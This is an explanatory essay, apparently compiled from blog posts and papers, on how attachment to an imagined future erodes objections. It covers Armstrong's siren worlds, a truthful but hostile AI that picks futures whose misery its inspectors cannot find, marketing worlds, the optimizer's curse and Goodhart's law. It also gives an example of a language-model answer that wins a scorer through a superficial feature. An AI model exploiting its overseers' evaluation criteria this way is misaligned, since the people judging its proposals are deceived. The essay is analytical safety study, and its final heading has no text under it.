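# How attachment to an envisioned future can override one's own objections

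## The claim that wanting a future can erase one's objections to it

Some philosophers and AI safety researchers worry that when someone pictures a future and comes to want it, the wanting can lead them to give less weight to the reasons against it. An envisioned future is a possible state of the world that a person pictures in some detail and believes they could bring about. A person is attached to that future when they want it strongly enough to affect how they judge the reasons for and against it. An objection is a reason against the future that they held before they became attached.

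The claim comes from *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, which Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, added on 13 July 2015 to his series of ideas for controlling AI, indexed in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015). "Friendly AI" was the usual name at the time for AI whose goals stay good for people. Armstrong had noticed that several problems in the field looked alike: AI systems that tamper with themselves to collect maximum reward, AI systems that build successors with dangerously different goals, and people who alter themselves to feel as happy as possible. Partway through, he remarks that when exploring a future world, you "could become so enamoured of it, that you overwrite any objections you ...". He adds that humans seem to fall into such traps very easily and that lost values tend not to come back.

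Armstrong makes this claim in two sentences and offers no experiment, historical case or citation for it. The surrounding argument, about how people revise their values in general, is more detailed.

### Reflective equilibrium and its stopping point

Armstrong's main example of a risky process is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls gave to moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from considered judgements, the ones they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. They look for general principles that would account for those judgements, and where the two disagree they adjust one or the other. For example, someone who holds that lying is always wrong might also think it right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, so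 either the principle or the judgement must change. In the wide version that Rawls preferred, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. They are aiming for a state, also called reflective equilibrium, in which their principles and particular judgements agree and nothing in them calls for further revision. Philosophers also use the phrase for a theory of when beliefs are justified, as the course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) points out, but Armstrong's worry is about the method, and in particular about how it ends.

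It ends, he says, when the person no longer feels any urge to change their values or their rules for changing values. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes nearly the same endpoint, where the person holds judgements, principles and theories that they are "un-inclined to revise any further". Along the way, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium*, they settle each conflict by what seems to them most likely to be correct. So the person uses their current outlook both to choose each change and to approve the result. Armstrong calls this kind of stopping rule self-referential. The person's original intuitions are inputs to the process but aren't part of the test for whether it is finished, so they can arrive at perfectly stable values that would have appalled them at the outset.

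Philosophers had noticed parts of this before. Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection may affect where they end up. Catherine Elgin warned that a set of beliefs may be coherent only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". She gives a person's initial commitments a presumption in their favour so that something outside the finished system anchors it. Michael DePaul gives initial commitments no such priority. He allows for moral conversion, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche, for example, and ends up with a worldview discontinuous with their old one. If DePaul is right, the disappearance of an old objection doesn't by itself prove that anything went wrong.

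Armstrong also argues that errors tend to make such a process stop too early. Any long reflection contains mistakes, whether from slips of reasoning, muddled concepts or the ordinary weakness of human brains, and he pictures them as noise. People whose values still conflict have a motive to keep revising them, so they may undo a mistake later, but a mistake that happens to remove the conflict also removes that motive. False convergence occurs when someone reaches a stable set of values because an error removed a conflict they never resolved.

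His example is a person who believes in preserving human cultures and also in individual freedom. The two collide often. A small religious community, say, may survive only if most of its children stay, and some of the children want to leave. A patient person might work out terms on which the community runs its own schools and every adult keeps a real chance to go, and would then have to rework those terms for the next hard case. Suppose instead that at some point they simply stop caring about freedom. The difficulty is over at once. Cultures should survive, the children should stay, and when the person checks what they now believe for inconsistencies they find none. Taking freedom up again would restart the old quarrel, and no value they still hold gives them a reason to want that. (They might rediscover freedom as a means, if they care about happiness and see that the children who stay are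 miserable. They would then give it up again wherever the children seemed content.)

Armstrong gives no formula, but a toy calculation with invented figures illustrates the effect. Suppose that in each round of reflection a person has a 1 per cent chance of dropping a given value by mistake and, once they have dropped it, a 0.1 per cent chance of taking it up again. The chance that they keep the value without a break for a hundred rounds is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the reflection went on indefinitely, they would hold the value about 9 per cent of the time (0.1 divided by 1.1). They would hold it less than half the time whenever loss was more likely than recovery. Armstrong asserts that people lose values more easily than they recover them, but does not show it.

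### How an objection disappears

Attachment can have the same result, and Armstrong compares it to a hack. His one sentence on it contains several steps, which are easier to see in an ordinary case. A woman is thinking of buying a remote farmhouse. Her objection is that her father is ill and the house is four hours from his. She starts to picture living there, and the more she pictures it, the more she wants it. As her desire grows, she gives her father's illness less weight, although she has learned nothing new about it. She reviews the decision once more, is happy with it, and signs. The self-reference is in that last review, because the attachment has already changed the person doing it.

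Each step here is a factual claim that could be false. Picturing the farmhouse in detail might put her off if those details include problems such as the boiler. She might also want it badly and still give her father's illness its full weight, as people do when they turn down a job they would love because someone needs them.

Her objection could also lose its force in other ways. She might come to believe, on no better evidence than before, that her father is recovering. She might still know that he is ill, and still mind, but not think about it while the estate agent is talking. Or she might come to care less about being near him. These losses differ in what would bring the objection back. A doctor's letter would correct the belief, and a phone call from her father would probably be enough to fix the lapse of attention. If she now cares less about being near him, she can read the letter,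 take the call, understand both and still object less strongly than she once did. Value drift is a change in what someone values that their earlier values would not endorse. Of these three losses, it is the only one that fits the warning that a lost value seldom returns. "Overwriting" an objection could describe any of them. In the comments under his post, Armstrong says that human beliefs and preferences are not clearly distinct. That may well be true, but his claim about permanence depends on the distinction.

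An exchange in the same comments shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of loss has occurred. One commenter observed that Westerners have largely stopped valuing the honouring of ancestors, though it conflicts with nothing else they value; it is burdensome, and ancestors don't demand it. Another replied that people had changed their minds about the facts, since they no longer believe that the dead exist to have relations with. A third pointed out that many Westerners tell pollsters they believe in an afterlife, yet don't honour their ancestors much either. Armstrong's own explanation was that people tend to pay lip service to burdensome commitments while avoiding the burden. The participants could not agree whether the practice had declined because people had lost a value, lost a belief or merely stopped following through.

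### Answering an objection and overriding it

People are right to drop many of their objections. Answering an objection means dropping it because of evidence or argument that one would have accepted beforehand. If the woman finds a good nurse who will visit her father every day, and learns that he would like to spend his summers at the farmhouse, she has answered hers, because she would have agreed before she ever saw the house that this met her worry. Overriding an objection means dropping it, ignoring it or giving it less weight because one wants the future, without such evidence or argument. If she has only spent a month picturing the garden, and four hours no longer seems very far to her, she has overridden her objection.

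Her motive does not determine whether she has answered the objection or overridden it. She may have rung the nursing agency because she wanted the house, and what she learned there still answers the objection. If she had overridden it instead, her decision might still be good, since the objection may have been a poor one, but the way she dropped it would be a fault.

The two can feel the same to her, because either way she remembers having had a worry, notices that it has gone, and can give a reason if a friend asks. They differ in whether she would have accepted that reason in January, before she saw the house. She has to work that out in April, using beliefs, attention and values that attachment may have altered. Rawls's conditions would rule out her judgement because she now stands to gain from one answer, but she can apply them to herself only if she notices that she has become partial.

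There is some evidence that reflection is bad at catching influences of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2015 work by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Order and framing are very different from desire, so the finding applies to attachment only by analogy.

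### Whether the loss would show up later

One commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* doubted that there was a trap. The commenter argued that deleting a value does not make a morality more self-consistent, because the result no longer agrees with the original morality. In the commenter's view, better values come from redefining the old ones more accurately while still covering the situations in which they mattered. The commenter was discussing siren worlds, futures that look excellent on inspection but hide something terrible. The same reasoning implies that a person attached to a bad future would notice that it fell short of something they originally valued and would repair the inconsistency.

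Armstrong replied that people fall easily for certain kinds of seduction and trickery, and that some AI designs might have equally serious weaknesses of their own. "Defining what is a legit change and what isn't is the challenge here," he wrote.

The commenter's point holds when what has been lost is belief or attention. If the woman talked herself into thinking that her father was recovering, his next fall will show her that he isn't, and she will be sorry because she still cares. But if she has come to care less, his fall won't reveal any inconsistency to her. To find one, she would have to compare her present values with her original ones and give the original ones some authority, which a stopping rule based only on present values never requires.

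Giving the original values that authority also protects any bad values among them. Another commenter, discussing a proposal to forbid changes that make a morality simpler, imagined someone who believes that morality requires treating people differently according to their race. Giving up this distinction would make the person's morality simpler, so the proposal would forbid it, even though hardly anyone today would want the distinction restored.

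Checking each change as it comes is not enough either, as Armstrong explained three weeks later in *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*. He considers an argument from population ethics made up of trillions of small steps, such as adding some happy people or making happiness more equal. Each step seems acceptable, but the end point is a world with trillions of people in unremitting agony, which counts as an improvement because it also contains enough happy people. Someone using what he calls differential reasoning accepts this world because each step seemed acceptable. Someone using integral reasoning rejects it and infers that some step must have been wrong, without being able to say what was wrong with it. Armstrong suggests that a standard such as self-consistency may need outer limits based on integral reasoning, though he concedes that these look less elegant and are harder to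 justify.

The woman could drift the same way. One week four hours seems manageable, the next a monthly visit seems enough, and each concession would satisfy the person she was a week earlier. "Beforehand", in the definition of answering an objection, therefore has to mean before the attachment began. A commenter on the later post objected that finding each step acceptable but the total horrifying proves only that there is an error somewhere, and that the error may be the horror. The reply was that these are values, so deciding which side to correct already means choosing which values to keep.

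## Thought experiments about futures that look better than they are

The woman who wanted the farmhouse knew that her father was ill and how far away he lived. Suppose she had instead bought a house closer to him, whose seller had hidden the dry rot. She could have inspected it carefully, cared about her father and her savings as much as before, and still bought a bad house. Armstrong described this sort of mistake on the scale of a civilisation in 2014, a year before his remark about attachment. His post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* introduced the siren world, a future that scores very highly when inspected but hides terrible features. The post also contains his fullest description of someone becoming attached to a future, in which deception and attachment are hard to tell apart.

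### An honest adviser with bad intentions

Armstrong starts with a secretly evil superintelligent AI that people have confined so that it can only answer them. They ask it to design future worlds and to list the steps for creating each one. They inspect the designs, and if they approve of one, they follow its steps, which Armstrong assumes will work perfectly. The constraints keep the AI honest, and it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose.

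Armstrong argues that this gives the AI enough opportunity, because inspection criteria, however clever, are far simpler than a whole universe. The criteria are everything a judge uses to assess a possible future, including her values, the way she looks around, the impressions she follows up, the yardsticks she uses to summarise what she sees, and any devious plans for finding out what is really going on. The AI looks for a design that contains as much misery as possible while still satisfying the criteria. He thinks it would probably succeed unless the criteria were perfect, and people with perfect criteria would already have solved the problem of telling an AI what is good.

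The difference in complexity does not by itself prove that a horrible future could pass the judge's questions. A judge who asks a hundred yes-or-no questions can receive about 10^30 different sets of answers. There are far more possible futures than that, so many must produce identical answers, but it doesn't follow that any of those futures is horrible. If one of her questions reliably picked out everything she would mind, no horrible future could pass. Armstrong must therefore also assume that nobody has such a question. This is plausible, because "Is anyone suffering?" doesn't help in a universe where somebody always will be, and "Is there more suffering than I would accept?" works only if the AI knows what she would accept and is bound by it.

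Suffering is also easy to hide in a very large future. To use invented figures, if a future has a trillion people and the AI has made one in a million wretched, a million people are wretched. A judge who interviewed a thousand inhabitants at random would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing them all. If the AI had made one in a hundred wretched, that chance would be only about one in 23,000. Random checks limit the proportion of people who suffer unseen, but in a big enough world a tiny proportion is still an enormous number.

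### The same futures with nobody to design them

Armstrong then removes the AI from the thought experiment, since he had used it only to make siren worlds easy to imagine. If an AI could design such worlds, they are among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so an unrestricted search through all possible futures would find them. The judge would rate them as highly as before because her criteria are the same.

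He had a particular proposal in mind when he asked what such a search would find. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing the values down directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed that his was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

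A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, explains how the proposal works. One makes a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The brain eventually produces a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a score, and the AI adopts it. Nobody has to run the centuries of reflection. The post compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is exact although nobody can count them, and the hope is that a capable AI could at least estimate the answer. *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea by defining the utility U(w) of a world w as how good one would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then take the action with the highest expected U.

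Armstrong saw that an AI looking for the world that scores highest with such a judge would be doing much the same thing as the evil adviser, but without ill will. Christiano replied in the comments that his proposal had not called for such a search. He had used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, and he didn't see why anyone would make the searching process more powerful than the process that evaluates what it finds. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it is less reassuring about an AI that later pursues the resulting score with all its ability, because that AI could find any mistake in the score.

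The person inside the definition could also go wrong. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal from the same year, a commenter worried that the AI might make the hypothetical human produce a goal that was easy to maximise. A simpler problem is that someone who spends centuries thinking about possible futures could become enamoured of one and lose their objections to it. Because the definition makes their final opinion the standard of what is good, losing those objections would not count as a loss. The definition is self-referential in the same way as Armstrong's stopping rule for reflection.

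Armstrong concedes that a search may well turn up good worlds more often than siren worlds. A siren world has to contain both the misery and the machinery for concealing it, and being happy is probably easier than pretending to be happy while in torment. Two commenters on his post gave reasons to think siren worlds might be less rare, each involving an AI that designs the world it lives in. One pointed out that a botched attempt at a good AI could easily produce a world that only looked wonderful, and that people are more likely to build a botched AI than a perfect one. Another imagined a future containing an AI that would exist only if the inspector chose that future. This AI would have a reason to fill its world with persuasive arguments, perhaps on a billboard at the very spot where the inspector looked.

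### Why the best-looking future may be a poor one

Futures with no hidden evil can be dangerous too. A marketing world is a future optimised to impress the inspector by any means available. It is probably bad in other respects, because those affected the search only if the inspector could see them.

To explain why such worlds should outrank good ones, Armstrong imagines a contest between two superintelligences. The first has a population of independently happy people, whom it does not aggressively compel. The second has human-like puppets, which it controls so well that no human observer can tell. An observer ranks the two worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know about. The second superintelligence can make every puppet do whatever raises the score. In the first one's world, some people will be asleep, quarrelling, or contented in ways that don't show, and it doesn't interfere.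 Armstrong says that really happy people don't go about announcing it in case somebody is watching, so the puppets should get the higher score.

Extra checks would change which worlds ranked highest but wouldn't remove the problem. If people rank futures by a summary, run the best through automated tests and then take a quick look themselves, the search will favour futures that have a good summary, pass the tests and appeal to the person looking. Armstrong compares this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People could safely compare only a limited number of futures before this happened, but he doesn't think they should stop comparing them altogether.

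One commenter found siren worlds possible but marketing worlds implausible, because good things tend to come together. The commenter argued that asking only for a low abortion rate would very probably also bring less poverty, less sexism and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answered that it would produce a world in which nobody conceived, or possibly one with no people. Many worlds may do well on both abortion and everything else, but the world with the very lowest rate need not be among them. He added that a marketing world is optimised to convince people to choose it, so the AI would take away real liberty wherever that made the world look freer. The commenter was not persuaded, and later argued that an AI asked to make a fast, efficient and durable car would make it aerodynamic without being told to, and would have to work harder to get the same performance from a car shaped like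 a brick. A free, educated and fairly equal society might likewise bring low crime with it, the commenter said, and people able to build such an AI could surely explain liberty to it. Armstrong replied that building a powerful AI is much easier than motivating it to respect liberty.

The car is a good example for the commenter because a stopwatch measures speed directly. An inspector has no such instrument for liberty. She has to infer it from what people say and do, which a sufficiently able puppeteer can arrange. Where she can measure a quality directly, the commenter's argument is strong, and the search will tend to produce whatever that quality depends on as well. The argument is much weaker for freedom or contentment. Faking these might still be harder than providing them, as the commenter suspected, but neither the commenter nor the inspector had a way to compare the two.

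A more optimistic view is that the top-scoring future might simply be a good one. Someone suggested testing this by analogy, by finding the image that an AI classifier rates as most cat-like and seeing whether people think it looks like a cat. A reader who had seen such images said they usually looked like mutant cats, with three faces and five eyes. If futures are like that, the highest-scoring one would contain much of what people want, but put together wrongly.

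These pictures differ from the better-known adversarial images, which somebody has altered subtly so that a classifier confidently mistakes a vase for a cat, for example. Adversarial images show that a classifier can be badly wrong about some images, but it may take an attacker to find them. The most cat-like image is closer to Armstrong's case, because it results from maximising the classifier's score. Classifiers may also be improving. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on LessWrong, where Armstrong was writing, says that larger ones rely more on shape and make mistakes more like those of human vision, though adversarial images still fool them. Google DeepMind (2024) reported experiments in which the alterations that mislead a classifier also systematically influenced human judgements.

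The comparison between the classifier and the inspector has limits because, unlike the classifier, the inspector can reflect on her first impression. Her mistakes are also harder to catch. If the classifier picks a picture of a cat with three faces, a person can look at it and see the mistake, but the inspector has no better judge to consult about a future she picked by her own best criteria.

### The inspector whose doubts become confirmations

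Armstrong also imagines inspecting the siren world himself. At first it looks complicated, wrong and scary, but a hint of something more makes him want to look further. He begins to see patterns, and seems to understand both this world and what goodness is. The world confirms his ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, including some he had only half formed and others he didn't know he had. What he sees prompts him to invent his own thought experiments, and further exploration confirms what he learned from them. Each doubt is "systemically resolved into a new glorious confirmation" of how well the AI understands what he values. He could keep looking for years without finding the suffering in this world, which is hidden at a level of complexity his mind will never reach.

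People who are sure that they would never fall for this are welcome, Armstrong says, to imagine the AI fooling somebody else.

The inspector does much of the persuading himself. Nobody tells him what to value. He makes discoveries, enjoys them, and has less and less reason to expect that his next doubt will turn out to be justified. Armstrong doesn't say whether the inspector's values change in the process, and the passage makes sense either way.

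Two different things could be happening to him, and either would feel to him like growing wiser. He may be learning what he valued all along and be mistaken only about the facts. In that case he has answered his objections rather than overridden them, because he would have accepted the same answers before he ever looked at this world. The answers were true as far as they went, but the AI chose which truths he came across. Or looking at this world may have changed him. He comes to want it, and by the end of the first year a reply he would have thought feeble on the first day strikes him as profound. He is then overriding his objections, and he would be doing so even if the AI had nothing to hide.

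It helps to ask separately whether the judge knows about the defect and whether her values have changed. The two houses give an example of each combination of answers.

| | Her values are unchanged | Her values have changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The defect is hidden** | She doesn't know about the dry rot and would refuse the house if she did. A siren world can work entirely in this way. | She doesn't know about the dry rot, and she now wants the house so much that she cares less about its condition. Armstrong's inspector may end up like this. |
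| **The defect is in plain view** | She knows that her father is four hours away and minds as much as ever. She may refuse the house, find him a good nurse, or fail to think about him while the agent is talking. | She knows that her father is four hours away and no longer minds very much. Attachment has changed what she values. |

A siren world can deceive a judge whose values never change, and more information would correct the mistake. Similarly, a surveyor who found dry rot in a farmhouse would save a buyer from purchasing it. He couldn't help a buyer who already knew everything about the farmhouse and had stopped minding how far away it was. Attachment can therefore override an objection to a defect the person knows about. Sometimes this happens because she stops paying attention to the defect, even though her values haven't changed.

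The hardest case is a judge who faces both a hidden defect and her own growing attachment to the future she is judging. By the time a report of the defect reaches her, she has already begun to care less about what it says. More inspection is the obvious protection against a hidden defect, but in Armstrong's story the inspector came to love the world by inspecting it at such length.

### Whether anyone could be shown such a future

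An early commenter objected that nobody can search through universes, since even simulating the Earth would take more computing power than anyone has. The commenter did not see how to be "seduced by a siren that can't sing to me". Armstrong still took the problem seriously, because Christiano's proposal seemed to him to raise it and because people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it. Doing that would not require a search through every possible universe.

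The argument resumed a year later under Armstrong's post on reflection and self-consistency, where a critic estimated that fully simulating a country or planet would need a computer with roughly the mass of that country or planet. Armstrong answered that an AI acting as a guide could pick out the attractive features and choose how much detail to show in each place. It could even present a siren world entirely in text, answering the judge's questions with technically accurate descriptions. Another participant added that an AI might work out by approximation that a judge would love a certain world, then build it without having simulated it in any detail.

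This answers the objection about computing power, at least for a judge who examines one proposal at a time. People choose houses, careers and governments based on descriptions, and a description leaves out far more than a simulation would. But relying on descriptions also removes some of what made the original story so alarming. Armstrong said that the more information an AI can convey to people, the better its chances of seducing them. A judge who reads a few pages of text knows less about the proposed future and has less reason to be enchanted by it. She seems more likely to be deceived than to have her values changed, although a long conversation might do both.

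A different complaint was that the set-up makes no sense. If people can trust the AI, they could have it learn what is good from a large body of human culture and explain it to them. If they can't, they shouldn't ask it to design futures. In Armstrong's story, the AI can be trusted to tell the truth but is still dangerous because of what it chooses to propose. The 2015 critic thought a contained, truthful and hostile AI was so obviously unsafe that nobody needed a scenario to prove it. Armstrong said he was checking whether people would be safe if the containment and truthfulness worked. Since they would not be, there was no need to find out whether either was achievable.

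Some participants thought people hardly needed an AI to lead them into siren worlds. One listed the divine right of kings, fundamentalism, communism and fascism as cases in which people had set up dictatorships because they envisioned a world that was never realistic. The commenter argued that exploiting people this way requires a good enough model of their desires and blind spots, but no model of the physical world. People then abandon their old values because they believe the new ones are necessary to reach the world they envision. The critic replied that this changed the meaning of the term. A siren world looks very nice in high resolution and is horrible inside, whereas these were ordinary people vaguely imagining things and not thinking them through.

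The critic is right about the term, because somebody who dreams of a perfect society and never asks who will run the prisons has not been fooled by a brilliantly designed future. But the commenter's version describes attachment more accurately than the siren world does, because in it people give up values they already held. Even the sceptic who said that universes can't be searched thought people would probably rush to accept the first future that looked good and discard some of their values in the process. To tell whether political believers have really done this, we need their own accounts of themselves rather than a list of regimes.

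### Yudkowsky's warning about detailed futures

Five years before Armstrong wrote about siren worlds, the AI theorist and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about the pleasant futures people imagine for themselves. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination* dates his essay *Seduced by Imagination* to 16 January 2009. In it, Yudkowsky argues that people know so little about the future that their hopes for it should be vague. He also thinks it unwise to dwell on a detailed, delightful future, because nobody can live there yet and dwelling on it can drain emotional energy from one's actual life. He says the temptation is worst when someone has just been badly hurt and most needs hope.

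Yudkowsky worries that people who daydream about a good future will do too little, including too little of the work that might bring it about, whereas the person in Armstrong's remark is in danger of pursuing the future they imagine. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that books, films and games had affected him as Yudkowsky described while he was growing up, until the characters in his books felt more real than people did. He was describing a loss of interest in the present, which involves no objection to any future. The closest the essay comes to discussing lost objections is the point, in the summary that MinibearRex reprinted, that very specific pleasant scenarios can "make us forget what we don't know". Someone who forgets how little they know about a future loses a good reason to be cautious about it, though a reminder would restore it.

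Yudkowsky gives a closer example from his own experience in *Eutopia is Scary*. He built an imaginary world out of ideas that made him uncomfortable. For example, its people had rejected the concept of science as the public knowledge of humankind, which he loved. To his surprise, this world seemed to work better than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look sober and safe, and he found it so seductive that he had to work hard not to be drawn in. A person can evidently be attracted to a future even when they know it contains something they dislike. But he had also come to think that this world might work better than his others, which gave him some reason to reconsider his objection, and by his own account he resisted the attraction.

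## The mathematics of picking the best-looking future from many

Anyone who compares many futures and picks their favourite will tend to overrate it, even if nobody designed it to deceive them and their own values never change. How much they overrate it depends on how many futures they compare and what sort of errors they make.

### Why the favourite disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines what happens when people estimate the value of each option and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors in their estimates average zero, the chosen option probably came out on top partly because they overestimated it, so it tends to be worth less than they expected.

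The EA Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces a simple example from their paper. Three alternatives are all worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of one unit. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment from choosing it is also 0.85. A buyer who judged thirty equally good houses this way and chose the one with the highest estimate should expect a disappointment of about 2.0.

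When the alternatives differ in true value, the best one is chosen more often and the expected disappointment is smaller, though not as small as Smith and Winkler first thought. After finding an error in their simulation, they corrected their estimate from 0.22 to 0.54 for three alternatives whose true values lie one unit apart (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Someone choosing among those three would pick the best one 73 per cent of the time but would still, on average, get less than they expected.

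Suppose someone compares 1,000 futures whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The errors in judging them follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. A future's apparent value is its true value plus the error, so apparent values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best-looking future appears to be worth about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Since true value and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that on average, and the future is really worth about 2.3.

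The chosen future is disappointing, but it is still better than one chosen at random, which would be worth zero on average. A perfect judge would have found one worth about 3.2. Searching more futures still helps, because the best-looking of a million would appear to be worth about 6.9 and would really be worth about 3.4. Even a judge whose errors were three times as large would get a future worth about 1 from the first thousand, although it would appear to be worth about 10.

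A judge who knows how large her errors tend to be can correct for them. She multiplies each apparent value by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of her errors. This lowers her expectations, but it can change her choice only if she judges some futures more accurately than others. Suppose V is 1, a distant utopia appears to be worth 4 with an error variance of 3, and a modest reform appears to be worth 3 with an error variance of 0.5. After the correction, her estimates are 1 for the utopia and 2 for the reform.

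### When more searching makes things worse

The optimizer's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that become targets. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to an observation Charles Goodhart made in 1975. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also summarises them. A buyer who ranks houses by their photographs could encounter all four.

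Regressional Goodhart is the effect that Smith and Winkler described. Some houses look better in photographs than they are, and these are overrepresented at the top of a buyer's list. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Larger windows usually make a house both prettier in pictures and nicer to live in, but the most photogenic house may be a glass box that is unbearably hot in July. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. People who look after their roofs may also put flowers on the table, but asking a seller to put out flowers won't improve the roof. Adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent, such as a seller who learns how the buyer chooses and photographs the house from the side without the damp.

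Armstrong's evil adviser is an adversarial case, while a siren world that an unrestricted search finds without anyone's help is closer to an extremal one.

The calculation with 1,000 futures assumed that very large errors almost never occur. If they are merely uncommon (heavy-tailed, in statistical terms), a larger search can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the judge errs as before, except that she overrates one future in 1,000 by a further 10 units. If she compares 100 futures, there will probably be none of these among them, and her choice will be worth about 1.6 on average. If she compares 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one. She will almost certainly rank such a future first, whatever its real value, and the average value of her choice falls to about 1.0.

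El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the general form of this dependence on the errors. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

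In the example with the extra 10 units, the judge still does no worse than chance, because her huge errors fall on good and bad futures alike. She does worse than chance only if the futures she overrates most also tend to be bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of this. A language model can produce three answers. Two come up 49 per cent of the time each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2 per cent of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that earns points. The answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst one ranks first, even though higher scores go with better answers over the model's usual output.

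When someone generates answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average acceptability of the answer they keep rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four. With a hundred answers it falls to 0.47, because the bad answer then has an 87 per cent chance of being among them.

### One siren in a million worlds

The same arithmetic applies to whole futures. Suppose that one possible world in 100 is acceptable and that one in a million is a siren, which outranks every acceptable world. Using her criteria, the judge passes both kinds and rejects all others. If she looks at n random worlds and takes the highest-ranked, her chance of choosing a siren is 1 − 0.999999^n.

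| How she chooses | Chance of a siren | Chance that no world passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of 100 | 0.01% | 37% |
| Best-looking of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| Best-looking of 10,000 | 1% | practically zero |
| Best-looking of 1,000,000 | 63% | practically zero |
| First world that passes | 0.01% | zero, since she keeps looking |

A judge who takes the first world that passes will look at about 100 worlds on average. There are about 10,000 acceptable worlds for every siren, so her risk of choosing a siren is about 0.01 per cent.

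Armstrong recommended weaker searches for this reason. One was satisficing, or settling for something good enough. For example, the judge would decide what counts as a really great world and then choose at random among all the worlds that qualify. In the invented case, this carries the same 0.01 per cent risk as taking the first one.

Armstrong also considered having the judge rank only a limited random sample of worlds. If one world in 10^100 were acceptable and one in 10^120 were a siren or marketing world, he said, the judge might search 10^101 or 10^102 worlds. That sample would very probably contain an acceptable world and almost certainly no siren. When a commenter proposed taking the first acceptable world instead, Armstrong agreed that this was better.

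Armstrong also proposed comparing only realistic futures. People might pick 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity, such as whether to support a particular charity or switch on a particular AI. These give 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible worlds. He expected that a set this small would not include a marketing world, and he thought that decisions chosen for their importance would lead to an acceptable world more often than chance would.

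In the invented case, however, the judge chooses from 33 million worlds. If these were random draws with one siren in a million, about 34 of them would be sirens and she would almost certainly choose one. If only one world in ten billion were a siren, her risk would be about 0.3 per cent. The proposal therefore depends on how rare sirens are among the worlds that the 25 decisions produce, and Armstrong has no way to estimate that.

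He also set a condition he called absolutely crucial, that none of the AIs in question should be optimising for the inspection criteria. If one of the 25 decisions is whether to switch on an AI that does, that AI will be running in half of the worlds, and it could have made all 16,777,216 of them appealing. Taking the first acceptable world needs a similar condition. A seller who knows that a buyer will take the first house she likes can make sure she sees his house first.

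### Whether a weaker search is any better aimed

A commenter on Armstrong's proposals objected that a weaker search doesn't select for the values missing from the judge's criteria either. Suppose her criteria measure comfort and ignore liberty. If she settles for a little less comfort and picks at random among the worlds that qualify, she still isn't selecting for liberty. The most comfortable world is unlikely to be the freest, but if comfort and liberty are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, she can expect as much liberty in that world as in any other. She also designed her criteria to approximate everything she values, so she might reasonably expect the top world to be better than average.

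Armstrong replied that the risk depends on whether the sample contains even one siren, because that siren will rank first. This is right if sirens outrank everything else, but the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If sirens scored only as well as acceptable worlds and the judge broke ties at random, her risk of choosing a siren after searching a million worlds would be about 0.01 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

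Another commenter gave a reason to believe the assumption. Better worlds generally tend to look better, but among worlds that already look excellent, real improvements are hard to find, while exploiting a human bias is about as easy as ever. At some point, exploiting the judge's mistakes becomes the easiest way to raise the score. This is plausible, but it leaves that point unspecified, and the commenter accepted that the top-scoring world might still be very good.

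The objector also noticed that Armstrong's realistic futures have an advantage over random ones. People with ordinary human values help bring realistic futures about, so these may contain a good deal of liberty even if the judge never asks for it. If so, the judge is safer because of where her options come from, and how hard she searches among them matters less.

### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

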